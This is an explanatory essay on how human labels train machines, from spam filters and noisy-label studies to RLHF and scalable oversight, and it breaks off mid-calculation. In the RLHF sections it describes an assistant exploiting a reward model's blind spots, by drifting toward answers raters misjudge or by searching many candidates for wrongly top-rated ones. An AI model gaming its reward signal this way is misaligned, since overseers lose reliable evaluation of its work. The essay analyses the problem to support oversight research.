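# Human labels as a training signal for machines that surpass their labellers, from spam filters to AI models

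## How a spam button trains a machine

In machine learning, a label is a person's judgment of one item, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "better" or "worse" for a chatbot's answer. Developers use labels to train and test machines. The people who provide them, called labellers, may be ordinary email users, paid raters or specialists. Their labels provide the training signal, the information that determines which way a learning system changes. Labels are an imperfect substitute for the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each item.

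Training a machine on human labels raises few difficulties while the labellers judge better than the machine. Once the machine surpasses them, a disagreement may be the labeller's mistake, and further training may teach the machine that mistake. Spam filters are a good first example because a reader can work through a simple one by hand, and researchers have measured both the filters and the people who label for them. AI assistants also learn from human judgments, in a partly similar way.

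### What one click changes

*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) defines a spam filter as an automated technique that identifies spam to prevent its delivery. The filter usually takes messages one at a time and sends each to the inbox or a quarantine folder. A reader who finds a mistake can report it, and the filter may use the report when it classifies later mail. In Gmail, clicking "Report spam" sends Google a copy of the message. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, the more a user reports, the more efficiently Gmail identifies similar mail.

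A filter built by the programmer Paul Graham shows how reporting a message as spam can train a machine. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) started with two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. His program split every message into words and fragments of code, counted how often each occurred in each collection, and used the counts to calculate, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam.

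Suppose that spam and legitimate mail arrive in equal amounts, and that a certain word occurs in 40% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. Out of 100 spam messages, 40 contain the word. Out of 100 legitimate ones, 2 do. So 40 of the 42 messages with the word are spam, which is 95%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(spam | word) = (0.40 × 0.5) / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

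The two 0.5s are the shares of spam and legitimate mail in all mail. If only one message in ten were spam, a message containing the same word would have a 69% probability of being spam. Graham's formula leaves these shares out, in effect assuming that spam and legitimate mail are equally common. He also doubled the counts for legitimate mail, because most users mind losing a real message far more than seeing an unwanted one. This lowers the 95% to 91%.

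A single word rarely settles the matter. Graham's program takes the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from an even 0.5 and combines them. It multiplies the probabilities together, does the same with their complements (one minus each probability), and divides the first product by the sum of the two. A message whose only telling words stand at 0.95 and 0.20 would score

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83

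and would reach the inbox, since Graham counted as spam only what scored above 0.9. The multiplication treats each word as independent evidence, which words in real sentences are not. It worked well anyway. On Graham's own mail the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and produced no false positives, that is, no legitimate messages wrongly marked as spam.

Suppose a new user has 100 messages in each collection, and "refinance" occurs in three of the spam messages and two of the legitimate ones. Without the doubling, the word's spam probability is 60%. If the user then reports another message containing "refinance", the spam collection grows to 101 messages, four of them with the word, and the probability rises to 66%. If the user had deleted that message normally instead, Graham's scheme would have filed it as legitimate, and the probability would have fallen to 50%. The message's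 text is the same in both cases, so only the user's choice of button changes the score of the next email containing "refinance".

Graham wanted each user to have a separate filter, so that a click would affect only that person's mail. Large providers pool their users' clicks, so one person's label helps decide what strangers receive. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google kept statistics on the spam and legitimate mail coming from each sender, based partly on automatic classification and partly on clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Mail from a sender with a very low reputation went straight to the spam folder. The clicks also fed a learning system that inferred new rules.

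### What the button does not record

Users don't label most messages, so a spam filter needs a rule for the unlabelled ones. Graham proposed two delete buttons, one for spam and one for other mail, and treated every message not deleted with the spam button as legitimate. This rule causes trouble at Gmail's scale because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, users label only the filter's mistakes, and many rarely label anything. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training data as legitimate mail. Google used rules of thumb to reduce the problem when it chose messages for training.

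Mistakes are harder to catch when a filter wrongly blocks a sender, because the mail goes to a folder that the user may never open, and then no correction arrives. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* warns that such feedback can cripple simple learning methods that adjust only after a mistake. How often users check the folder is uncertain. Google's engineers wrote that a large number hardly ever do. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reported a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to its website, in which 52% said they checked regularly and only 12% said they never did. Readers of a site about malware and spam are hardly typical email users, though, so the poll does little to overturn Google's observation. Graham had already noted that the better a filter gets, the more likely its users are to ignore everything it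 catches. As a filter improves, it therefore receives fewer of the labels that could show its remaining errors.

A click on the spam button is ambiguous too. Chang, Yih and McCann note in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) that users commonly report newsletters they once signed up for instead of unsubscribing. In *The Underused Unsubscribe*, the filtering company Cloudmark says it sorted the reports from one large American client and found that only about 40% concerned genuine spam. A Cloudmark engineer says in the company's *Spam and the Human Condition* that many users seem to treat the button like a delete key.

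Surveys give different estimates of how many people use the spam button on mail that is merely unwanted. ClickZ's *Why Easy Unsubscribing Really Is Better* reports that 20% of respondents admitted using the button to unsubscribe. In a marketing-industry survey covered by Daily Research News Online's *Survey Reveals Spam Misconceptions* (2008), 56% said they sometimes reported mail from senders they knew or mail that did not interest them. The questions differed, and marketers have an interest in blaming the recipient. Some recipients have a fair excuse. In a survey for 2025 described in MediaPost's *Boxed Out Of The Inbox*, 47% said they would report an email if it offered no way to unsubscribe.

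Whether a bored subscriber is wrong to click the spam button depends on the definition of spam. The click is correct under the definition Google's engineers used, which counts anything the user does not want, but wrong under Cormack's, which requires that the message was sent indiscriminately. The button does not record which definition the user had in mind or why they clicked. Chang and colleagues found the resulting disagreement in Hotmail's data from April and May 2007. They grouped near-identical messages into campaigns, and about a quarter of the campaign messages belonged to campaigns that between 20% and 80% of the recipients who labelled them had called spam. Even a good filter will disappoint some of those recipients if it treats every copy of a message the same way.

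Hotmail could at least get labels for mail that users didn't bother to report. It asked more than 200,000 volunteers a day to label a message picked at random from their incoming mail, whether the filter had delivered it to the inbox, sent it to the junk folder or deleted it. Each volunteer got at most one request a day. The sample still missed mail that Hotmail's block lists had rejected on arrival.

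Providers also disagree about how far to trust unverified reports. In Microsoft's post *The Merits and Hazards of Two-Point Filtering*, an experienced spam analyst grants that a large community trains a filter faster than a few analysts can and that users correct one another's mistakes. The analyst still prefers a smaller group of accurate labellers, because wrong labels do damage until users correct them. The post gives no figures, and its argument depends on the type of mistake, since random errors tend to cancel out over many labels but errors that most users share do not.

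### From reports to ratings

AI companies train assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to rate highly. The process starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater labels them by picking the better one, much as a user labels an email by reporting it as spam.

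The developers then use many such picks to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the rating of a new output. It takes a request and an answer and returns a number. In the usual formulation, the difference between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer A. That chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. When the scores are equal and the rater prefers A, training raises A's score and lowers B's, much as the click raised the probability for "refinance".

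The reward model resembles the spam filter, since both predict a person's verdict on a piece of text. RLHF then adds another stage. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described this as an advantage of using a model to predict the reward, since a system can then learn from attempts that nobody has labelled.

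Ratings of AI answers share some of the spam button's faults. A rater may pick an answer after checking the facts or just because they liked the tone, and the recorded choice is the same in both cases. Missing labels are less of a problem, because the developer chooses which answers raters see, as Hotmail chose which messages its volunteers labelled.

The main difference is that a filter sorts messages other people wrote, while an assistant writes the text that the reward model judges. Training changes the assistant to produce more of whatever scores well. A filter with the same blind spot as its raters would make mistakes on messages that happened to fall there, but if the reward model has learned that blind spot, training can move the assistant's answers towards it.

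Spammers adapt their text to the email filter. Google considered sorting the spam folder by score, which would have helped users find mistakes, but Taylor and colleagues saw that it would also help spammers who test whether their messages get through. In RLHF, by contrast, the assistant learns by receiving a score on every attempt. Training can go wrong without any ill intent, because it strengthens whatever scored well, including answers that raters scored highly by mistake.

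### Scalable oversight and two claims

The wider problem is called scalable oversight, though the meaning of the term has shifted. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it for cases where someone could judge a system's work correctly, but not often enough to train it. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody has time for that after every training run, so they rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. Gmail's shortage of clicks is a problem of this type, and Hotmail's daily poll is one answer to it.

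*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets a harder condition. It defines scalable oversight as the ability to provide reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance. Giving labellers more time may not help at that point, because the model may have knowledge that the labeller lacks. The term now covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks where unaided people cannot judge the output reliably. BlueDot Impact, which runs a course on AI alignment, also says such methods are needed because simple human feedback fails when a task is too complex for people to judge accurately at the scale that training needs.

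Graham's spam filter gives some early reason to doubt the claim that a machine trained on people's labels can never judge better than they do. The argument for the claim is that the machine has only the labels to learn from, so the labellers' mistakes limit how well it can judge. Graham had spent about six months writing rules by hand before he tried counting words. From the counts, he learned that "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. This is modest evidence, since Graham remained the judge of every message, and finding a clue he had overlooked is different from correctly classifying a message he had misjudged.

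But labels are seldom the machine's only source of information. A filter can also use sender histories and other users' reports, which the recipient never sees. Bowman and colleagues observe that in medicine, a language model has memorised far more research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of inaccurate material. A model could therefore surpass its labellers even if it learned nothing from their labels that they did not already know.

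The other claim is that when a machine judges better than its labellers, they cannot tell whether it is right. Suppose a filter quarantines a convincing message that appears to be from the recipient's bank, and the recipient rescues it and clicks "Not spam". The log now shows a filter error. If the message was a forgery, the filter was right, and a false label has gone into the training data as evidence against its correct decision. Nobody could tell this case from a real false positive by reading the log.

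Someone could still telephone the bank, and the speaker in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives roughly this reply. The speaker grants that supervising a yes-or-no task without the correct labels seems impossible at first, but supervisors have other resources: tasks they can judge, help from AI, code they can run, and experts they can pay for better labels. How far these resources stretch is an empirical question, separate from whether machines can surpass their labellers at all. To test whether a machine has surpassed its labellers, a researcher compares both with answers more trustworthy than the labellers' own. To test whether people can check the machine's work, the researcher has to withhold those answers from the judges and count how often they accept the machine's verdict when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

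## Measuring the labellers and whether the filter has passed them

In *Better than Human*, an early attempt to compare a spam filter with its labeller, Yerazunis (2002) reported that CRM114, a filter he wrote, made three errors on 2,374 new messages over two weeks, an accuracy of 99.87%. To measure himself, he sorted a set of 1,900 messages by hand twice and found three errors of his own, an accuracy of 99.84%. He concluded that the filter was "better than human", or at least more accurate than he was.

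The filter's lead is very small. The filter and Yerazunis each made three errors, and a fourth by the filter would have lowered its accuracy to 99.83%, below his. The filter's score also depended on Yerazunis's own labels, since he decided which of its verdicts were wrong. He allowed for this with a margin of error of 0.16 percentage points, his own error rate, which is larger than the filter's error rate of 0.13%.

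People online then repeated Yerazunis's figure for his own accuracy as a fact about people in general. Mason (2004), in *The 'humans are 99.84% accurate' figure*, objected that it came from one person doing the task once. At twenty seconds a message, sorting 1,900 messages takes more than ten hours, and a tired reader makes more mistakes. Yerazunis also hadn't made clear how much of each message he looked at. Mason quotes a commentator who adds that Yerazunis had already seen the messages and was marking his own work. Fatigue would lower the measured accuracy and familiarity would raise it, so it is hard to say whether the figure is too low or too high.

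Another problem with sorting the same mail twice is that it exposes only the messages that a person changes their mind about. It would not have revealed any message that Yerazunis misjudged the same way both times.

A sounder procedure is to have different people label the same items independently and to estimate their error rate from how often they disagree. To compare the machine with the labels, researchers can then check which agrees more often with a third verdict, given by someone who has seen neither the labels nor the machine's output. Between 2005 and 2009, email researchers did all of this on one collection of messages.

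### The organisers' labels and the public's votes

The collection came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which ran public tests of spam filters. Cormack and Lynam (2005) explain in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* that they combined about 43,000 emails made public by a federal investigation of the energy company Enron with about 50,000 spam messages from 2005, which they altered to look as though Enron staff had received them. A filter that detected these alterations would have seemed better than it was, but according to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006), the results indicate that none did.

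To label the Enron mail, Cormack and Lynam first ran an existing filter over it and used the results as provisional labels. They then ran several other filters, and wherever a filter's result differed from the current label, a person read the message and decided which was right. They repeated this with different filters, correcting the labels each time. To count as spam, a message had to come from someone with no current relationship to the recipient, which was often hard to establish. Betting-pool announcements, stock tips and religious mailings were first labelled spam, and many later turned out to be legitimate. The organisers eventually built a tool to search the rest of the collection for evidence that someone had subscribed.

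All this work was necessary because ordinary user feedback was too inaccurate to test filters against. Cormack and Lynam had also studied the mail of one user, Mr X, who reported his filter's mistakes as he noticed them. Labels based on his reports alone left 421 spam messages marked as legitimate. A perfect filter tested against those labels would have seemed to quarantine about 4.5% of his legitimate mail.

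The organisers' method can also miss errors, though. A person reviewed a message only when a filter disagreed with its current label, so nobody rechecked a message that the label and every filter got wrong.

The consultant John Graham-Cumming set out to check the organisers' labels by asking the public. His website, described in *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), showed visitors emails drawn at random from the 92,189 in the collection. Visitors saw a picture of each message as it would appear in Outlook, along with the raw text and full headers, and clicked "This is Spam", "This is Ham" (legitimate mail) or "I'm not sure". Every so often the site asked visitors to prove they were human by copying distorted letters from an image, and they misread about a fifth of these images.

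After a few weeks the site had collected more than 207,000 votes on 81,013 of the messages. The votes matched the organisers' labels on about 92% of those messages. The votes were tied on 2,992 messages, and another 1,894 had only one vote, which went against the label. On the other 1,618, several people had voted and the overall vote contradicted the organisers' label.

Graham-Cumming read some of the 1,618. Voters had mistaken a genuine e-card and a genuine US Airways marketing email for spam, and many had accepted a fraudulent PayPal message as legitimate. The organisers had also wrongly labelled an email to an alumni mailing list as spam, and several voters had called it legitimate.

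He estimated that people classify around 98% of messages correctly. The 1,618 messages are 2% of those voted on, which fits his estimate, but that count leaves out the ties and the single dissenting votes. Later work on the same votes found that individual voters made mistakes considerably more often.

The voters were also judging other people's mail. An Enron employee would have known whether they had dealt with a company before, but a visitor to the site had to guess. People would probably label mail like the US Airways email more accurately in their own inboxes than they did on SpamOrHam. But they may also be less careful there, because most clicks on a spam button happen in passing, while SpamOrHam's visitors had come to sort mail and were paying attention.

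### From disagreement to an error rate

In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) used the SpamOrHam votes to measure both the voters and the filters. They kept the 80,476 messages with at least two votes and picked two votes at random for each message. The two votes disagreed on 8,113 messages, or 10%.

Suppose every volunteer has the same probability e of being wrong about any message, and that one volunteer's mistake makes another's no more likely. With only two possible verdicts, two volunteers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Either the first errs and the second doesn't, with probability e(1 − e), or the other way round, with the same probability. So

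2e(1 − e) = 0.10, which gives e ≈ 0.053

and each volunteer is wrong about 5% of the time. Cormack and Kołcz give 5.2%. The answer is slightly more than half the disagreement because both volunteers are sometimes wrong together. At this error rate that happens on about one message in 350, and the two votes then agree.

If the three discrepancies between Yerazunis's two passes could have arisen in either pass, the same formula gives him an error rate of about 0.08% per decision and an accuracy of 99.92%, which is better than his filter's.

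Kolcz and Cormack (2009), in *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise*, found that people's labelling errors in email depend substantially on the kind of content. Because errors aren't spread evenly over all messages, the formula's answer is too low. If volunteers always label nine messages in ten correctly, and half of them get the tenth wrong, their average error rate is 5%. Two volunteers disagree only on the hard messages, and only half the time, so the overall disagreement rate is also 5%, which the formula converts to an error rate of 2.6%. If everyone were wrong about the same messages, there would be no disagreement at all. The figure of about 5% for the SpamOrHam volunteers is therefore best read as a minimum.

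The calculation works equally well for raters who choose between two AI answers. The developer only has to show some of the same pairs to a second rater.

### The same filter against three answer keys

Cormack and Kołcz then tested seventeen spam filters on these messages. Each filter classified a message before receiving the first volunteer's vote as its training label. At least 5% of these labels were wrong. The researchers kept the second volunteer's vote out of the training and scored the filters against it, since neither the filters nor the first volunteer had influenced it.

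The best filter disagreed with the second volunteer on 6.76% of messages, while the first volunteer disagreed with the second on 10%. The filter had learned from one set of volunteers, yet it predicted a new volunteer's verdicts better than another volunteer did. This is the most direct evidence that the filter had surpassed its labellers, and it doesn't require estimating anyone's error rate.

The 6.76% is far too high an estimate of the filter's error rate, because most of it comes from the second volunteer's mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz illustrate the problem with a filter that misclassifies 0.5% of messages, tested against labels that are wrong on 6%. If all the filter's errors fall on messages where the label is also wrong, the two disagree on 5.5% of messages. If none do, they disagree on 6.5%. A filter with twice as many errors could disagree with the labels on anywhere from 5% to 7%,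 so the worse filter might appear more accurate. AI benchmarks with faulty answer keys have the same problem.

The measured error depends heavily on the answer key, as the results for two of the seventeen filters show. Both are support vector machines, which learn the boundary that best separates two classes. The researchers set one to allow some labels to fall on the wrong side of its boundary, while the other was made to fit every label as closely as possible.

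| Answer key | Filter set to tolerate wrong labels | Filter fitting every label closely |
|---|---|---|
| Second volunteer's vote | 6.76% | 9.71% |
| Organisers' labels | 1.82% | 5.99% |
| Labels fused from many filters | 0.85% | 5.37% |

For each figure, Cormack and Kołcz adjusted the filter's cut-off score until its error rates on spam and legitimate mail were equal. By this measure, the tolerant version was the best of the seventeen filters and the other version was the worst. Even against the fused labels, which gave it its lowest error rate, the worst filter was wrong about as often as the volunteers it had learned from. Learning from thousands of people's labels was therefore not enough to surpass them, and whether the filter did so depended on a single setting.

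The best filter's error falls to 1.82% when measured against the organisers' labels. Some of this error still comes from mistakes in those labels, since Cormack and Kołcz estimate the organisers' error at 2.7%. From the two sets of labels, they could conclude only that the filter's true error rate was probably between 0.9% and 3.6%.

They combined the filters to make a better answer key, converting each filter's scores to a common scale and training another model to merge them into one label per message. The merged label could still be right when one filter made a mistake that the others didn't share. The best filter's error against these labels was 0.85%.

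This figure may be too low. The best filter was graded against fused labels that it had helped produce. All the filters in the study judged messages by their text alone, and Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge that the fused labels might partly represent "group think". If a fraudulent message has convincing text, every filter may accept it. The fused label will then be "legitimate", and the test will count the best filter's mistake as correct.

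The filter's error rate can be roughly estimated without the fused labels. If the filter's mistakes and the volunteers' mistakes were independent, a filter with error rate f would disagree with a volunteer with error rate e at the rate f(1 − e) + e(1 − f). With 6.76% disagreement and e = 5.3%, f ≈ 1.6%, nearly twice the fused figure. A slightly higher volunteer error rate would make the two estimates agree, and this is quite possible because 5.3% is a minimum. Either way, the filter made far fewer mistakes than the volunteers, but it is hard to tell whether it made a third as many or a sixth.

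People could do as well as the best filter if more of them judged each message. If each volunteer is wrong on 5.3% of messages and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three would be wrong on only about 0.8%. The best filter had learned from tens of thousands of votes, so perhaps unsurprisingly it matched a panel of three and beat a single volunteer.

### Judging only the disputes

Cormack and Kołcz also used a method that compares two sets of labels without an accurate answer key. An independent judge looks only at the messages where the two sets differ and decides which label is right. Exactly one label is right in each case, because one is "spam" and the other is "legitimate".

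The first volunteer and the organisers disagreed on 5,535 messages. The second volunteer sided with the organisers on 4,068 of them and with the first volunteer on 1,467. The result was almost the same when the two volunteers swapped roles. The organisers' labels were clearly more accurate, even though the volunteer judging each disagreement made mistakes as often as the one being judged.

A mediocre judge is good enough because its mistakes hurt both sides. Suppose A and B disagree on 1,000 messages and A is right about 700 of them. A judge who is right 60% of the time will side with A on 420 of the 700, and will also side with A by mistake on 120 of the other 300. That makes 540 for A and 460 for B. A judge guessing at random would give A 500, give or take about 16, so a result of 540 is unlikely to be luck. More generally, if A is right in a share s of the disputes and the judge is right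 with probability q, the judge sides with A in a share

(1 − q) + s(2q − 1)

of them. Whenever q is above one half, this is above one half exactly when s is. A worse judge shrinks the lead, and the researcher can make up for it by collecting more disputes. With a judge who is right 55% of the time, A's lead in the example shrinks to 520 against 480, and it takes about 4,000 disputes to reach the same confidence.

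The method ranks the two sides but doesn't measure how often either is wrong. When it used a volunteer's votes to compare the seventeen filters, it found a statistically significant difference in roughly nine out of ten pairs, and none of the significant results contradicted the ranking based on the organisers' labels. Cormack and Kołcz also point out that it could identify a radically new filter that had found errors in the existing labels. A conventional test would count each such discovery as an error by the filter.

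The judge must beat chance on the disputed messages specifically, which are often the hardest. Someone who is right about 95% of all mail may still be wrong about most of the forgeries that a good filter catches and other people miss. The judge's mistakes also must not favour either side.

That second condition is in doubt for the study's most striking comparison, between the best filter and the organisers' labels. Measured against the volunteers' votes, the filter was significantly more accurate than those labels, which had taken experts months of going back and forth between filters and human readers. But the filter had learned from the same public whose votes decided the disputes. If that public has a broader idea of spam than the organisers do, the filter will have learned that idea too, and will score higher for matching it.

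There is evidence of such a difference. The volunteers labelled nearly 60% of the messages as spam and the organisers labelled between 57% and 58%, a gap too large to be due to chance across 80,476 messages.

### When the majority defines the truth

Cormack and Kołcz dealt with this difference by defining the true class of a message as the majority opinion of the whole population that the volunteers came from. Under this definition, the volunteers have no systematic error and differ from the truth only at random. A filter is good insofar as it predicts what most people in that population would say.

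This is reasonable for the US Airways email, because whether such mail is unwanted is largely up to the people who get it. It makes much less sense for the PayPal message. If most people would accept the fraud, this definition makes it legitimate mail, and a filter that blocks it has made an error. The study can therefore show that a filter predicts majority opinion more reliably than one member of the public does, but not that the filter is right where the majority is wrong.

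People may also disagree without anyone being wrong. Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007), in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, use the term "gray mail" for messages that a person could reasonably call either spam or legitimate. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of email users want unsolicited offers from companies they have already dealt with, while one-third consider such offers spam. *Shades of Gray* (2014), a later study of mail that is hard for filters to classify, also found many newsletters and commercial offers among such mail.

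Gray mail inflates any error rate derived from disagreement. Two users will disagree about an offer of this kind 44% of the time, so if one message in ten is such an offer, these messages add more than four points to the overall disagreement rate. The formula would turn that into an error rate of over 2%, even though every user had correctly reported their own preference.

The proportion of gray mail varies by sample. Yih and colleagues read 418 messages from Hotmail's volunteer programme and judged 163 of them to be gray. They also tried four ways of finding such messages automatically. Selecting messages that a filter was unsure about worked worst, perhaps because these included disguised spam that confused the filter. Training ten filters on separate data and selecting messages they disagreed on worked better. Training a detector on mass mailings that recipients had labelled differently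 was the most precise method, except when the aim was to catch nearly all gray mail. Using a separate filter for gray messages reduced the amount of spam that got through by about 2% to 6% at low false-positive rates.

A provider filtering gray mail gains more from learning each user's taste than from looking for a correct label. Chang and colleagues added a simple model of individual preferences to a general filter and caught up to 40% more of the gray messages that their recipients considered spam. Raters of AI answers can also disagree because of taste, for example over which of two poems is better, but when they disagree over whether a proof is valid, at least one of them has made a mistake.

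### Do people's errors do more harm than random ones?

The choice of answer key also explains a disagreement about how badly faulty labels damage a filter. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, trained filters on labels containing both random flips that they added and "natural" mistakes that people had made. Wrong labels could harm or even break the best filters of the time. Changes to the filters protected them well against the random flips, but the natural mistakes remained difficult to handle.

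A year later, Cormack and Kołcz questioned this conclusion, which Cormack had helped to reach. They argued that errors in the labels used for scoring had distorted the earlier results for the best filter, the support vector machine set to tolerate wrong labels. One of their measures was how often a filter gives a randomly chosen legitimate message a higher spam score than a randomly chosen spam message. By this measure, the support vector machine had an error of 0.30% against the organisers' labels, behind seven other filters, but 0.041% against the fused labels, ahead of every other filter. They concluded that filters cope about as well with people's errors as with random ones, and that learning from faulty labels makes filters somewhat worse, but much less so than the earlier paper had suggested.

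Both answer keys are biased on this question. The organisers' labels exaggerate the harm from natural errors, because they count a filter as wrong when it has learned the public's broader idea of spam. The fused labels hide some of the harm. If the volunteers' mistakes follow a pattern, many filters can learn the same mistakes, which then enter the fused labels and are scored as correct. Random flips have no pattern for filters to learn, so their harm is not hidden in this way. Kołcz and Cormack themselves found that people's errors depend on content, so this objection is more than hypothetical. Cormack and Kołcz showed that the earlier paper overstated the damage, at least for its best filter, but they did not show that natural errors are as harmless as random ones.

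Cormack and Kołcz repeated their method on a second collection, from a spam-filtering competition held at the 2008 Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS). Its 198,574 messages were delivered to volunteer customers of a large email provider and labelled by the people who received them, so strangers didn't have to guess about other people's mail. The eleven filters had error rates of about 4.5% to 10.5% against the recipients' labels, and 1.1% to 7.9% against fused labels. They take the drop as a sign that the recipients made random errors about as often as the SpamOrHam volunteers had.

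The evidence here is weaker than for the Enron collection. Each message had only one label, so nobody could compute a disagreement rate or ask a second volunteer to settle disputes. Taste also matters more when people label their own mail. If a recipient reports a newsletter that most subscribers like, the filters may well classify it as legitimate, and the fused label will then replace the recipient's judgment about their own inbox. Some apparently random errors in these labels could be gray mail, which some recipients want and others don't.

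Other researchers' results point to a similar human error rate. Cormack and Kołcz cite reports that people misclassify 3% to 7% of messages when asked to label them. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh describe error rates of 5% or more as typical of users' labels. They add that suitable filters can learn from such labels and make many times fewer mistakes.

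### People against newer phishing mail

Those figures come from an era of fairly crude spam. Recent results are much worse for phishing, which is mail that tries to trick people into giving up passwords or money. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), researchers asked people to sort synthetic company emails. The participants classified 82.1% of all the messages correctly, but they did better on the legitimate ones (88.8%) than on the phishing (74.7%). Because the emails were synthetic, the researchers had an answer key that did not depend on majority opinion, so they could detect mistakes that most people make, which was impossible with the SpamOrHam votes alone.

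The comparison with the Enron mail is loose, since these participants faced phishing and the SpamOrHam volunteers faced mostly ordinary spam. Still, a filter wouldn't have to be very good to beat a labeller who misses one phishing email in four. Extra votes would also help less than they did for spam. Even if the participants' mistakes on phishing were independent, a majority vote of three people would miss about 16% of the phishing emails.

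Labellers' mistakes may well not be independent. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studied phishing emails that a language model had tailored to individuals using their public social media posts. Participants rated these emails as more realistic and less suspicious than a set of phishing samples collected from elsewhere. They gave ratings rather than a decision about each email, so the study has no error rate to compare with the others. But among the 35 AI-written emails, those that seemed more personal and came from a more credible sender tended to arouse less suspicion (the correlations were −0.49 and −0.44). If the same features lower most people's guard, mistakes will be concentrated in the best-crafted emails, and a second or third labeller is likely to make the same mistake as the first.

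## Deciding whether the labels can still be trained on

The SpamOrHam volunteers mislabelled about one message in twenty, but the best filter trained on their votes outperformed them. A low error rate doesn't guarantee that result, because the outcome also depends on which examples the labellers get wrong.

Suppose 10,000 messages include 500 convincing frauds. One group of labellers mislabels a random 5% of the messages, which gives 500 wrong labels, about 25 of them on frauds. A filter that can recognise these frauds is trained on about 475 labelled as spam and 25 labelled as legitimate, so it learns to block them. It may make no true errors, but a test against the labels will still count 500 errors, a rate of 5%.

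A second group passes all 500 frauds and labels everything else correctly, so its error rate is also 5%. A filter that learns from these labels passes the frauds too. Its true error rate is 5%, but none of its errors show up when it is tested against the labels. Anyone who chose between the two filters by their test scores would pick the worse one.

Agreement among labellers is just as misleading. The second group looks more reliable than the first because its members agree on every message, but paying for extra votes would not lower its error rate.

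### How much error a learner can tolerate

The theory behind the first case goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their example is a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers by sight. During a training period the official searches every traveller and notes who was smuggling. Sometimes a search misses the contraband, or an innocent traveller is carrying something that another person hid in their luggage. Angluin and Laird assume that each result is wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others. As with the filters and the volunteers, a rule for spotting smugglers whose true error rate is d will then disagree with the search results at the rate

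e + d(1 − 2e)

As long as e is below one half, this is smallest when d is zero. The official should therefore choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest results. Given enough travellers, that rule is very likely to be close to correct, even though it will seem wrong for a fraction e of them.

More noise makes the right rule harder to find. If a fraction e of the results are wrong, the rate at which a rule with true error d disagrees with them is higher than a perfect rule's by d(1 − 2e). That gap is 0.9d when 5% of the results are wrong and only 0.1d when 45% are. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the second official must search about 81 times as many people. At 50% the gap is zero, and the results contain no information about which rule is right.

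In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues let the error rate differ between the two classes, as when users miss spam more often than they report legitimate mail as spam. They adjust the penalty for each training mistake so that on average it equals the penalty under correct labels. On one artificial dataset, their method reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

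A learner that can tell kinds of items apart will disagree with the labels least often if it gives each kind its more common label. So the general condition for training on the labels is that they are right more often than wrong for each kind of item. Angluin and Laird's single error rate is the special case in which every kind is equally hard to label.

Average accuracy cannot establish that this condition holds. The people who sorted synthetic company mail in the NEST-Phish study caught about 75% of the phishing. They could have caught 90% of four-fifths of it and 15% of the remaining fifth. A filter that could distinguish that fifth would learn to deliver it. A less capable filter might not separate those messages from the rest, and so block them. A more capable learner can therefore learn more of its labellers' systematic errors.

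Angluin and Laird contrast their random errors with malicious ones, where an adversary chooses some of the examples and their labels. They cite Kearns and Li's result that, for a very wide class of problems, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below the share of examples the adversary controls. In the 10,000-message example, 5% of the labels were wrong and the filter had a 5% error rate. Scammers don't choose the labels, but they write messages that people will mislabel, so their frauds are more like the malicious case than the customs official's.

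People who rate AI answers share mistakes too. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that raters asked to pick answers that satisfy certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive ones. They treat carelessness as a problem that better methods can reduce, but call people's inability to judge difficult work a fundamental limit of RLHF. In one experiment they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries. If those evaluators' verdicts were used to label whether a summary contains such an error, most of the flawed summaries would be labelled wrongly.

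### Why producing answers is harder than sorting them

Given plenty of data, a majority of correct labels is enough to train a machine that sorts items, but not one that produces them, because a machine that produces items can search for ones the labellers misjudge.

Suppose 1% of the answers a model might write are wrong but get the top rating. A system that only sorted answers would misjudge that 1%. Now let the model write 100 candidates and return the one with the highest rating, a method called best-of-n. The chance that at least one of the 100 is such an answer is

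1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

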